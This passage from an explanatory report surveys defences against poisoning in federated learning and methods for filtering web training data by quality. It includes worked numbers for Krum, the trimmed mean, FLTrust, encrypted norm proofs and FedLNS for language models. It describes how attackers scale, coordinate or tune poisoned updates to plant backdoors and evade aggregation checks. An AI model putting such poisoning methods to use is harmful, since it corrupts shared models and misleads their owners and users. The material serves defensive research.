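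*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested size limits against planted behaviour in two models. One classified handwritten digits and had 3,383 contributors, with 30 active in each round. The other classified small photographs and had 100 contributors, with 40 active in each round. A single attacker tried to make the first model label 7s as 1s and the second label green cars as birds. Multiplying the malicious update by 30 for the digits, or by 100 for the photographs, planted the behaviour in one round. Size limits of 4.0 for the digits and 5.0 for the photographs prevented this. When the attacker took part in every round, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of the targeted digits and 80% of the targeted photographs. Limits of 1.0 and 5.0 stopped that attack with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

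The right limit differs between projects. In these experiments, limits of 0.1 and 1.0 were so strict that they slowed training, while 10 and 30 let the attack through. Honest updates also get smaller as a model improves, so a fixed limit becomes more lenient over time. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the limit at 1.5 times the median size in the current round, since the median alone would exclude half the updates. This limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for the photographs, and it stopped the attacks without slowing training.

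The median size in the hospital example is 4.47, which gives a limit of 6.71. X is far above the limit, and E is slightly above it. If the server shrinks both to the limit, the average becomes (1.01, 1.72). X still does damage because the limit restricts the size of each update but not its direction.

Several attackers working together can therefore succeed where one cannot. On the digits, the attack had almost no success while attackers made up at most 6.6% of the active contributors, but it succeeded more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. A patient attacker can also stay inside the limit and target rare inputs, which honest updates seldom correct. Making the model misread half of the European-style sevens this way took 75 rounds.

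### Krum

Krum looks for the update with the closest neighbours. The server must first decide how many bad contributors, $f$, to allow for among the $n$ it has. As Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, describe it, each update is then compared with its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant who may behave in any way at all.) With $N_i$ for those neighbours, the score is

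$$K(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_2^2$$

and the lowest score wins. The server uses the winning update as the merged update and ignores all the others.

Suppose the server allows for two bad contributors among the seven, so it scores each update using its three nearest neighbours. The squared distance from B to A is $(4-3)^2 + (2-2)^2 = 1$. The squared distances from B to the others are 2 (to C), 2 (to D), 19.62 (to F), 74 (to E) and 377 (to X). The three smallest add up to 5, which is B's score. The same steps for E give 52 (to C), 60.02 (to F) and 61 (to A), or about 173 in total. B has the lowest score of the seven, so the merged update is B's value, (4, 2).

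F did no work, but it scores much better than E because its zero update is closer to the general hospitals' updates than E's honest update is. Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates. If it kept four here, it would average A to D and get (3.75, 2.5).

Krum depends on an honest majority. With three malicious contributors among seven, $f$ is 3 and Krum scores each update against only its two nearest neighbours. If the malicious contributors send identical updates, each of those updates has two neighbours at distance zero and gets the best possible score, zero. In general, $f$ identical updates can do this once $f - 1 \ge n - f - 2$, which means when they make up about half of the group. Krum also needs the honest updates to lie close together. If they are widely scattered, a small group of nearly identical updates can have the closest neighbours while being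 far from a majority, as in the attack on Krum in the previous section, where a fifth of the contributors were malicious.

### The coordinate-wise trimmed mean

The trimmed mean never scores a contributor as a whole. It takes one parameter at a time, sorts the values that the contributors propose for it, drops the $c$ largest and the $c$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $\Delta_{(1)}[k] \le \dots \le \Delta_{(n)}[k]$ are the sorted values for parameter $k$, the merged value is

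$$\Delta[k] = \frac{1}{n - 2c} \sum_{i=c+1}^{n-c} \Delta_{(i)}[k]$$

For the first parameter, the seven sorted values are −12, −3, 0.1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. With $c = 2$, the server keeps 0.1, 3 and 3, whose average is 2.03. For the second parameter, it keeps 2, 2 and 3, whose average is 2.33. The server drops both of E's numbers. It also drops the first number from B, the update Krum selected, but keeps the free rider's 0.1. The median is the extreme case, in which the server drops everything except the middle value.

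The trimmed mean is safe from extreme values as long as $c$ is at least the number of bad contributors. Since the server removes $2c$ of the $n$ values, this condition again requires an honest majority. Bad values inside the honest range can remain after trimming, and that range is wide when the contributors' data are uneven.

### FLTrust

FLTrust replaces the majority with a reference that the server makes itself. The server holds a small, clean dataset and trains on it each round, as the contributors do on theirs. It then measures how closely each contributor's update points in the same direction as its own update, $\Delta_0$. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. FLTrust sets negative values to zero:

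$$T_i = \max\left(0, \; \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0 \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert_2}\right)$$

Here $\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0 \rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long one, and takes an average weighted by trust:

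$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i T_i \, \dfrac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2} \, \Delta_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Suppose the server's data come from general hospitals and its own update is (4, 3), with length 5. For E, the inner product is $4 \times (-3) + 3 \times 7 = 9$, and the trust score is $9 / (7.62 \times 5) \approx 0.24$. X points in exactly the opposite direction and scores zero. F's noise happens to point slightly in the server's direction, so F scores 0.14, and the rescaling then makes its update 35 times as long. F's score is this high mostly because the example has only two parameters. With a million, the cosine between random noise and any fixed direction is typically around 0.001.

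FLTrust would still give X a score of zero even if most contributors were intruders. But the server's data must resemble the honest contributors' data. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic because a server rarely knows how the contributors' data are distributed.

| Method | Merged update |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.01, 1.13) |
| Size limit, with longer updates shrunk | (1.01, 1.72) |
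| Krum | (4.00, 2.00) |
| Trimmed mean | (2.03, 2.33) |
| FLTrust | (3.76, 2.67) |
| Average of the honest hospitals, A to E | (2.40, 3.40) |

All four methods come closer to the honest average than the plain average does. They all fall short of it on the second parameter, largely because they shrink, drop or give less weight to E's update.

### When honest updates lie far apart

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues blame uneven data for much of the trouble with the older rules. Honest updates vary so much that a poisoned one can hide among them. Researchers have responded with ever more complicated rules, many of which need clean data on the server or fail against newer attacks. The paper proposes to keep the trimmed mean or the median and make the set of updates more uniform before applying it. The method, FoundationFL, has four steps:

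1. For each parameter, find the largest and the smallest value that any contributor sent. The largest values form one extreme update, $\Delta_{\max}$, and the smallest form another, $\Delta_{\min}$.
2. Score each real update by its distance to the nearer extreme, $s_i = \min(\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_{\max} \rVert, \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_{\min} \rVert)$.
3. Take the update with the highest score, which is the one furthest from both extremes, and add several copies of it to the set.
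4. Apply the trimmed mean or the median to the enlarged set.

(The paper describes a high score as a sign of malice, but under its own formula a high score means the opposite, and the third step relies on that.)

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues prove that the method converges to nearly the right model under standard assumptions, including an honest majority. They tested it on six datasets against 12 attacks, compared it with 10 other merging rules, and report that it clearly outperformed existing defences.

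The choice of which update to copy looks fragile, however. In the hospital example, the extremes are (5, 7) and (−12, −9). X's update has stretched the range so far downwards that the general hospitals' updates are near the upper extreme, with scores between 4.0 and 5.4. E scores 8.0 and F, the free rider, scores 8.6, so the server copies F's update. With four copies added, the median of the 11 updates is (0.1, −0.1), and training almost stops. The example is severely simplified, with only two parameters, and the paper is about poisoning rather than free riding, but a central update can evidently still be a poor one.

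The attacker in the paper knows the merging rule and every contributor's update but cannot see the added copies. However, a fixed formula picks the update to copy, so an attacker with that much knowledge could work out which one it will be.

### Checking a limit on encrypted updates

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the combined update, which rules out most of these comparisons. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and the trimmed mean has to sort the values for every parameter. Both are very slow on encrypted numbers. A size limit is easier to enforce because it applies to each update separately, so contributors can check their own. Since a contributor might lie, the server requires a proof that the update is within the limit.

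The proof relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides a number, and the sender cannot change the number afterwards. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about the hidden number is true and reveals nothing else. In *RoFL*, a round goes roughly like this:

1. The server announces the limit. If it uses the median rule, contributors first report the sizes of their updates. The server need not verify these reports, because the median tolerates false ones from up to half of the contributors.
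2. Each contributor encrypts its update in a form that also serves as a commitment to every number in it.
3. The contributor attaches a proof that the hidden update meets the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs, discards any update whose proof fails, and decrypts only the sum of the rest.

The sum can be computed because the commitments can be combined without being opened. A commitment to the number $v$ has the form $C(v, r) = g^v h^r$, where $r$ is random and $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments gives $g^{v_1 + v_2} h^{r_1 + r_2}$, which is a commitment to $v_1 + v_2$.

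Proving that a hidden number lies below a limit takes more ingenuity. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To show that an update $x$ is no longer than $B$, the contributor finds whole numbers that fill the gap exactly:

$$B^2 = \lVert x \rVert_2^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

In the hospital example, $B^2$ is 45. B's update has a squared size of 20, which leaves 25, and 25 can be written as $4^2 + 3^2 + 0^2 + 0^2$. E's update has a squared size of 58, so it would need four squares that add up to −13, which is impossible because squares are never negative.

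A second check is necessary because these systems use clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a maximum. If the maximum were 100, for instance, the square of 45 (2,025) would wrap around to 5, making a large number look small. The contributor must therefore also prove that each number is small enough to prevent this.

Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model. In *RoFL*'s tests on a 16-processor machine, a contributor needed 5.5 seconds to prove a limit on each of 8,192 parameters, and the server needed about half a second to check the proof. At that rate, a contributor would need about nine minutes per round for the largest model tested, which has 818,000 parameters. *RoFL* reduces the time by checking a random sample of the parameters, which the server picks after the contributor has committed to all of them. If 1% of the parameters are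 over the limit, a sample of 1,000 misses all of them about four times in 100,000. Sampling works for a limit on each parameter but not for a limit on total size, because a single enormous value could wrap around and hide the rest.

Contributors can also disrupt the encryption itself, for example by sending inconsistent keys. In *RoFL* the server detects this but must abandon the round. Ma and colleagues designed a system to let the round continue. Each contributor encrypts its long update with a short key and splits the key among a committee of other contributors. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and the committee releases only the sum of the keys. A committee member who receives a faulty piece of a key can prove it to the server, which then removes the sender. This takes three exchanges of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 contributors, though each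 contributor does about 1.6 times as much computing. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, and the tested settings allow for at most 5% malicious contributors.

Other systems split each update into pieces held by separate servers. *PINE* (2023) checks whether an update split this way is within a size limit. The check adds little communication for models with 10,000 parameters and a negligible amount for larger ones.

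### Proving that the server applied its cut-off

Contributors may also have reason to distrust the server. It could leave out a rival's update, or announce one cut-off and apply another. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has the server prove that it followed its published rule. The server sees the updates unencrypted, so the scheme keeps them private only from the public and other contributors.

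Each contributor scales its update to length 1 and posts commitments to it on a public board that nobody can delete from. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference, $\bar{\Delta}$, and computes the cosine between the reference and each update. It restores the original lengths of the updates whose cosines reach the cut-off $\tau$, averages them, and publishes proofs that the cosines, the decisions and the average are correct. In the hospital example, A to D would score at least 0.98, F 0.20, E 0.17 and X −1.00. A cut-off of 0.903, the value in the timing tests, would keep A to D.

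The choice of rule owes a lot to what is cheap to prove. Cosines involve division and square roots, which are awkward in such proofs, but for an update of length 1 the condition is equivalent to

$$\langle \bar{\Delta}, \Delta_i \rangle^2 \ge \tau^2 \lVert \bar{\Delta} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \langle \bar{\Delta}, \Delta_i \rangle \ge 0$$

which needs only multiplication and comparison. The median would require sorting, and Krum would require all the distances between pairs.

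Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters, artificial data and tweet sentiment, with six attacks and 10% to 40% malicious contributors. On the handwriting, it classified every contributor correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, 91% of its decisions were right with 10% malicious contributors and 81% with 40%. Across all the tests, model accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points with the filter, 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The filter hardly improved on the median, which lost less on two of the three datasets (2.1 points against 3.0 on the tweets, and 2.4 against 3.2 on the artificial data), so the reason to prefer the cosine filter is that outsiders can check it.

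For 100 contributors and 100,000 parameters, the researchers estimate that the server would need 108 seconds to produce the proofs and that anyone could check them in 9 seconds. For 1,000 contributors and a million parameters, they estimate 30 minutes to produce the proofs and 14 minutes to check them. Those times would be acceptable for a group of hospitals that occasionally trains a model together, but a large language model has thousands of times as many parameters.

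The public record also doesn't reveal which updates the server rejected or how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn the cut-off, but it also means hospital E could send honest updates for months without finding out that the server had used none of them.

### Language models

Updates to language models are so long that ordinary variation among honest contributors can hide the signs of a bad update. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares only the changes to the model's normalisation layers, which are a small part of each update. These layers recur throughout a language model and rescale the numbers that pass from one stage to the next. In a model that represents each word by 256 numbers, a normalisation layer has at most 512 parameters.

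The server keeps a bank with the latest normalisation changes from every contributor it has seen. For each parameter it computes the median change in the bank, $m$, and the typical distance from that median, $d$, which is itself a median. A contributor's change $s$ then becomes a standardised deviation, and the contributor's score is the median deviation over all these parameters:

$$z_i[k] = \frac{s_i[k] - m[k]}{d[k]}, \qquad \delta_i = \text{median}_k \, \lvert z_i[k] \rvert$$

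For example, if the median change to a parameter is 0.02 and the typical distance from the median is 0.005, a change of 0.035 has a deviation of 3.

The server tests whether the current round's contributors look statistically like one group or two, rather than applying a fixed cut-off. If they look like one group, it accepts everyone. If they look like two, it keeps the group with the lower typical score, rejects the other, and merges the complete updates of the contributors it kept.

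Li and colleagues trained three small language models from scratch, each with 200 contributors, of whom 20 took part in each round. Malicious contributors trained their copies to predict random words. The table shows the perplexity of a GPT-style model when every contributor had a random share of the text. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 1,000 equally likely words.

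| Method | No malicious contributors | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1,243 | 1,591 |
| Size limit | 1,809 | 2,684 |
| Median | 1,485 | 1,751 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,450 |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,282 |

FedLNS almost cancelled the effect of the attack and barely reduced performance when there was no attack. It also had the lowest perplexity for the other two models, and when each contributor held text from only a couple of places in the collection. In those five comparisons, it beat the next-best method by 4% to 19%.

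The size limit, the median and the trimmed mean all did worse than the plain average under attack. The size limit was probably too strict, since it did a lot of harm even when every contributor was honest. The median and trimmed mean compare only the current updates, so they favor the attackers whenever most of the sampled contributors are malicious. This happens in about one round in nine when 80 of 200 contributors are malicious and the server picks 20 at random. FedLNS can instead compare the updates with a bank that covers most of the 200 contributors. Filling the bank before filtering seems to help. Compared with filtering from the start, waiting until the server had seen 150 contributors lowered perplexity over the first ten rounds of merging by 11% for the GPT-style model and 75% for a LLaMA-style model.

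With a perplexity above 1,200, though, these language models are far too weak to be usable, and the experiments don't show whether normalisation layers would reveal as much when contributors fine-tune a model that already works well. Training on random words is also a crude attack. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who imitate normal changes to the normalisation layers or return under new identities.

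### Flaws in how researchers test defences

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers from leading venues that propose defences against poisoning in federated learning, and found six recurring flaws in their experiments. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Models learn these digits so easily that they can do well even when training goes badly, so a weak defence looks strong. About 40% relied on simple attacks, such as swapping labels. Other papers used a training method that converges slowly. Khan and colleagues re-tested three representative defences and found that the flaws lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

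The choice of attack matters especially when testing scores that compare updates. A simple attack pushes the model in a fixed direction by a fixed amount, and the resulting update often stands out. In a stronger attack, the attacker searches for the largest push that the rule will still accept. An experiment with only simple attacks measures how well a defence works against attackers who don't adapt to it.

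The number of contributors also matters. Many studies, including the one by Khan and colleagues, assume that 20% of contributors are malicious. Two compromised hospitals out of six would exceed that share. In a very large phone network, according to Lycklama and colleagues, even 1% can mean hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices, so a defence that fails at 20% may still be good enough there.

By these standards, the evidence on how FedLNS handles attacks is thin, because it was tested against only one crude attack. Lesaignoux and colleagues used six attacks and three kinds of data, but they fixed the strength of some attacks in advance instead of tuning it to their cosine cut-off. Lycklama and colleagues' tests of size limits are more convincing because they used photographs as well as digits, and because all three of their methods for manipulating updates adapted to the limit.

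## Scoring training data by quality

Language models learn mostly from web pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from Reflection AI whose web data started as 245 billion raw pages. With Reject On Negative Impact, organisers could train a small spam filter to test each new email, but they can't train a language model to test each web page. They instead grade the text itself before training begins. Most people who write web pages never meant to contribute to a model, let alone attack one, so the filter mainly has to remove advertising, gibberish and lists of keywords.

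### Comparing pages with a reference set

One common method trains a classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, describe it roughly like this:

1. The organiser chooses a reference set, which is a small collection of trusted text, and an ordinary set, which is usually a huge web crawl.
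2. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers (384 in this study), so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. The organiser trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the two sets. Its score for a document, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the document came from the reference set.
4. The organiser scores a sample of ordinary pages to find the score that only the top share $k$ of them reach, and keeps every page at or above it.

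The reference set largely determines which pages score well. As background, *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. A popular newer classifier, DCLM, instead uses machine-written answers to instructions and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). DCLM therefore gives high scores to pages that read like helpful answers. Nait Saada and colleagues compared several reference sets and found none that was best on every benchmark.

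### Why the score is a ratio

Let $p_R(x)$ be the likelihood of document $x$ in the reference set and $p_O(x)$ its likelihood in the ordinary set. The classifier trains on equal numbers from both, so before it has any information about a document, each source has probability one half. For a perfect classifier, Bayes' rule then gives

$$s(x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_R(x)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_R(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_O(x)} = \frac{p_R(x)}{p_R(x) + p_O(x)}$$

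Dividing the top and bottom by $p_O(x)$, and writing $r(x) = p_R(x)/p_O(x)$, turns this into

$$s(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + 1}$$

The score always rises with the ratio $r$, so both rank documents in the same order. A page can therefore score well because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the ordinary web.

Suppose a classifier can recognise only a page's type, and the reference set is a collection of popular answers to everyday questions. The numbers here are invented, and other types make up the rest of both sets.

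| Type of page | Share of reference set | Share of ordinary web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice column | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.67 |
| News report | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Physics explanation | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Product listing | 1% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Scoring by resemblance to the reference set alone ranks advice columns first and physics explanations third. The classifier ranks physics explanations first because they are so rare outside the reference set.

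With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the advice columns and the physics explanations. Physics makes up only 2% of what it keeps, although it is 17% of those two types in the reference set, because the filter doesn't change the relative proportions of the types it keeps. A cut-off of 0.9 keeps only the physics. It removes the advice columns, the most common type of page in the reference set, so a model trained on the result would probably be bad at predicting the reference set as a whole.

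Another method, importance sampling, tries to match the reference set's proportions. In this example, it would draw five advice columns for every physics explanation.

### Better answers, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained 350-million-parameter language models on filtered versions of a public web collection, varying the reference set and the share of pages kept. They then measured how well each model answered school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and how well it predicted text from the reference set.

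Stricter filtering generally improved the answers, except when the reference set was a collection of mathematical web pages. In that case the strictest filters made results worse, perhaps because they kept only very specialised text. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the reference set first fell and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy itself. For two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

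To find out why, the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top-scoring part and made prediction of the lowest-scoring part much worse. The top-scoring part was also the most similar to the benchmark questions. In effect, the classifier had filtered the reference set too, and the part it scored highest happened to be useful for the benchmark. Models trained on data chosen by importance sampling predicted a general reference set better but answered the benchmark questions worse. They gave better answers only when the reference set was the benchmark itself.

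The study also reports that filtered data can be better than the reference set used to select it. Training on a large reference set gave 50.1% accuracy, while training on pages selected by comparison with it gave 53.8%. The difference may mostly reflect a stricter filter, since the reference set was itself the top 20% of a web crawl according to an earlier classifier, while the selected pages were a top 1%.

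Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean data should predict even the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data:

$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}})$$

This mostly held when the researchers scrambled the words in some documents to make the text dirty. It did not hold for the classifier's scores. Pages with middling scores did better on this test than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because they were more varied.

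The classifier rewards some features that have nothing to do with quality. One reference set consisted of documents shorter than most web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths in the reference set did not remove the bias, but training the classifier on ordinary pages of similar length did. The researchers could find this bias because length is easy to measure, but others may be much harder to notice.

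Most of these experiments used small models and a single benchmark, so the exact curves may not carry over to large models, but the argument about ratios does not depend on model size. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training. It treats that prediction as a stand-in for benchmark results, not as a property of the document.

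### Grading by a language model

An organiser can also describe good text in words and have a language model grade pages against the description. Penedo and colleagues, at the company Hugging Face, did this for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They had Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The prompt awards one point at a time:

- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
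- The second is for material that bears on education but may be superficial or badly organised.
- The third is for a coherent introduction to ideas from a school curriculum.
- The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material.
- The fifth is for outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow and contains nothing too complex.

The researchers prompted Llama 3 to write a brief justification before each grade and to focus on school-level knowledge, so that highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, would not get the best grades. An excellent research paper can therefore score lower than a decent school worksheet.

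Grading every page this way would have been far too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu with a fairly cheap commercial model would cost about $46 million. FineWeb, the collection FineWeb-Edu was drawn from, is more than 11 times as large, so labeling it at the same rate would cost roughly half a billion dollars. Penedo and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict Llama 3's grades, using 410,000 of the graded pages for training and the other 50,000 for testing. Running this model on all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

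Penedo and colleagues rounded the predicted grades to whole numbers and kept pages with at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests, such as one on predicting how everyday situations continue. A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as much, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

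The filter raised scores on the tests it was meant to improve. With the same amount of training text, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, the science benchmark, the scores were 57% and 46%. But the filtered collection had more pages about education and history and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it predicted academic papers better, but forum posts and some dialects of English worse.

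### Errors in the grades

At the cut-off of 3, the small model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. This score uses Llama 3's grades as the correct answers, so it measures how well the small model reproduces them, not whether they are sensible.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had three people grade each of 100 pages with the same instructions. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, a large gap when one point can decide whether a page gets into the training data. But the researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most when they altered the style, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

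Their main experiment tested whether a page's style affects its score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of pages moved from a score of 2 or below to 3 or above.

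Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call this a critical vulnerability. It shows that a page can pass the filter on presentation alone, but some of the higher scores may be deserved. A rewritten page may be clearer, and several developers deliberately train on rewritten web pages. It is hard to tell how many of the pages that crossed the cut-off were false acceptances without training a model on them.

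Copying grades from a larger model to a smaller one can also pass on errors. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a filter for Turkish text. Its developers had a language model grade about 6,000 documents and trained a mid-sized model to copy the grades, which it matched exactly 70.7% of the time. That model could process only about 97 documents per second, so they used 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions to train a model about 90 times as fast. The faster model agreed with the mid-sized one on 94.4% of new documents, but this doesn't show that its decisions were correct, because the mid-sized model often departed from the original grades. An earlier version discarded legitimate short texts, the opposite of the length bias in the Apple and Oxford study.

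### Practice in 2026

Developers still use both approaches, but many now divide pages into several tiers instead of simply keeping or rejecting each one. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and then divides each topic into 20 tiers by score, making 480 groups. This compares each page only with others on the same topic, so a good travel page no longer has to outscore a chemistry lesson. The developers can then decide how much text to take from each group.

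The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how a company built its own grader. The developers first tried the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and were not satisfied with either. They then prompted a strong language model to judge whether each of several hundred thousand pages was worth keeping, and trained a small classifier on its labels. The table shows the probability that each classifier scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5.

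| Test pages | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Beam's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the web | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.949 |
| Difficult cases chosen by hand | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.913 |

The test in the first row favors Beam's classifier, because the same language model labelled both the test data and the classifier's training data. The second row is a fairer comparison, but it uses only a small set of pages, such as well-written ones on taboo subjects, chosen to expose particular weaknesses. The strongest evidence comes from training models on text selected by the different classifiers. On general web text, a model needed 1.35 times as much computing to reach the same loss with DCLM's classifier as with Beam's.

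Beam's developers divided English web text into 20 tiers and kept the top nine, or 45% of the tokens. Text from the best tiers appeared about twice in training and text from the lower ones less often, for an average of about 1.5 times. This weighting was roughly 10% more efficient than sampling evenly from the nine tiers. In smaller experiments, keeping three tiers worked best for the smallest models and keeping six worked best for the largest, so the best strictness for a filter depends partly on the computing budget.

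Before any classifier runs, developers usually apply simple rules on things like length and repetition. Beam's developers compare such rules by how much they improve the average grade for the share of text they remove:

$$e = \frac{\text{average grade of kept text} - \text{average grade of all text}}{\text{share of text removed}}$$

A rule that removes a fifth of the text and raises the average grade from 1.5 to 1.7 has an efficiency of 1, while removing text at random has an expected efficiency of 0. They also found that a standard set of rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text they used. They avoided this by first sorting pages by subject and then developing separate rules for each subject.

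Developers who start with the same scores can choose different cutoffs. Nvidia published Nemotron-CC, a large web collection sorted into quality tiers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses the high, medium-high and medium tiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) leaves out the large medium tier and repeats the best text several times. The scores can also be wrong on unfamiliar material. Nvidia's developers scored translated pages the same way and discovered, after training had begun, that some advertisements and everyday conversations had received high scores.

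Most of these graders were first developed for English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer et al., 2026) extended two of them to more than 100 languages. The researchers translated about five million documents into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a small model to predict those scores from the original texts. Keeping the top 10% of pages in each language gave results comparable with existing multilingual filters, and the researchers found no harm on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. However, the model still learns an English grader's standards, and such tests hardly exist for many smaller languages.

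A single score also hides the reasons for a grade. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out that legal analysis may get a low educational grade despite its careful reasoning, while a good lesson may contain personal information. Their small language models describe each document by 18 properties, including reasoning, commercial bias and intended audience. An organiser can then select, for example, text with deep reasoning and no personal information. The largest model's labels agree fairly well with those of a leading commercial model (0.779 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although agreement with people's labels might be lower.

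The extra detail takes a lot of computing. The largest model needs about 10 GPU hours per million documents. Beam had 97 billion web documents left after removing exact copies, so describing them all this way would take about a million GPU hours.

### Volunteers and paid workers

When people write or label training data on request, the organiser can score the contributor as well as the contribution. An undated article on the technology site HackerNoon describes such a system for collecting summaries of news articles on Toloka, a marketplace for small online tasks. The article reads like promotion for the platform and gives no error rates, but it shows how the checks work together.

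Writers must first pass two English tests, and only the top 30% of those who pass may take part. Other workers then judge the summaries for harmlessness, truthfulness, helpfulness and fluency. These reviewers need training and a good exam result, and the organiser keeps testing them by mixing control questions with known answers into the real work. If the reviewers reject a summary, another writer gets the task.

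Control questions work well when there is one right answer. If a reviewer must get at least 8 of 10 yes-or-no questions right, someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, and someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time. A summary has no single right answer, so the writers need human reviewers. Control questions also tend to be clear cases, because the organiser has to be sure of the answer, so they are a poor test of how someone handles difficult ones.

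Once a writer has submitted three summaries, the organiser lets them continue only if reviewers have accepted more than 75% of their summaries. One rejection among the first three is enough to exclude a writer, because two out of three is 67%. The table assumes that each summary has the same independent chance of acceptance.

| Writer's chance of acceptance per summary | Passes after 3 summaries | Passes after 20 summaries |
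|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 96% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.6% |

Checking writers after three summaries excludes more than a quarter of the good ones and lets some poor ones continue. Waiting for 20 summaries separates good writers from poor ones much better, but the organiser has to pay for reviews of many more bad summaries. A compromise would be to exclude writers early only if reviewers reject all of their first few summaries.

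When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the organiser can ask several people and take a vote. In Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches the text. OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations for training chatbots, had volunteers rate messages that other volunteers had written.

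If each voter is right with probability $q$ and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1 - q)$$

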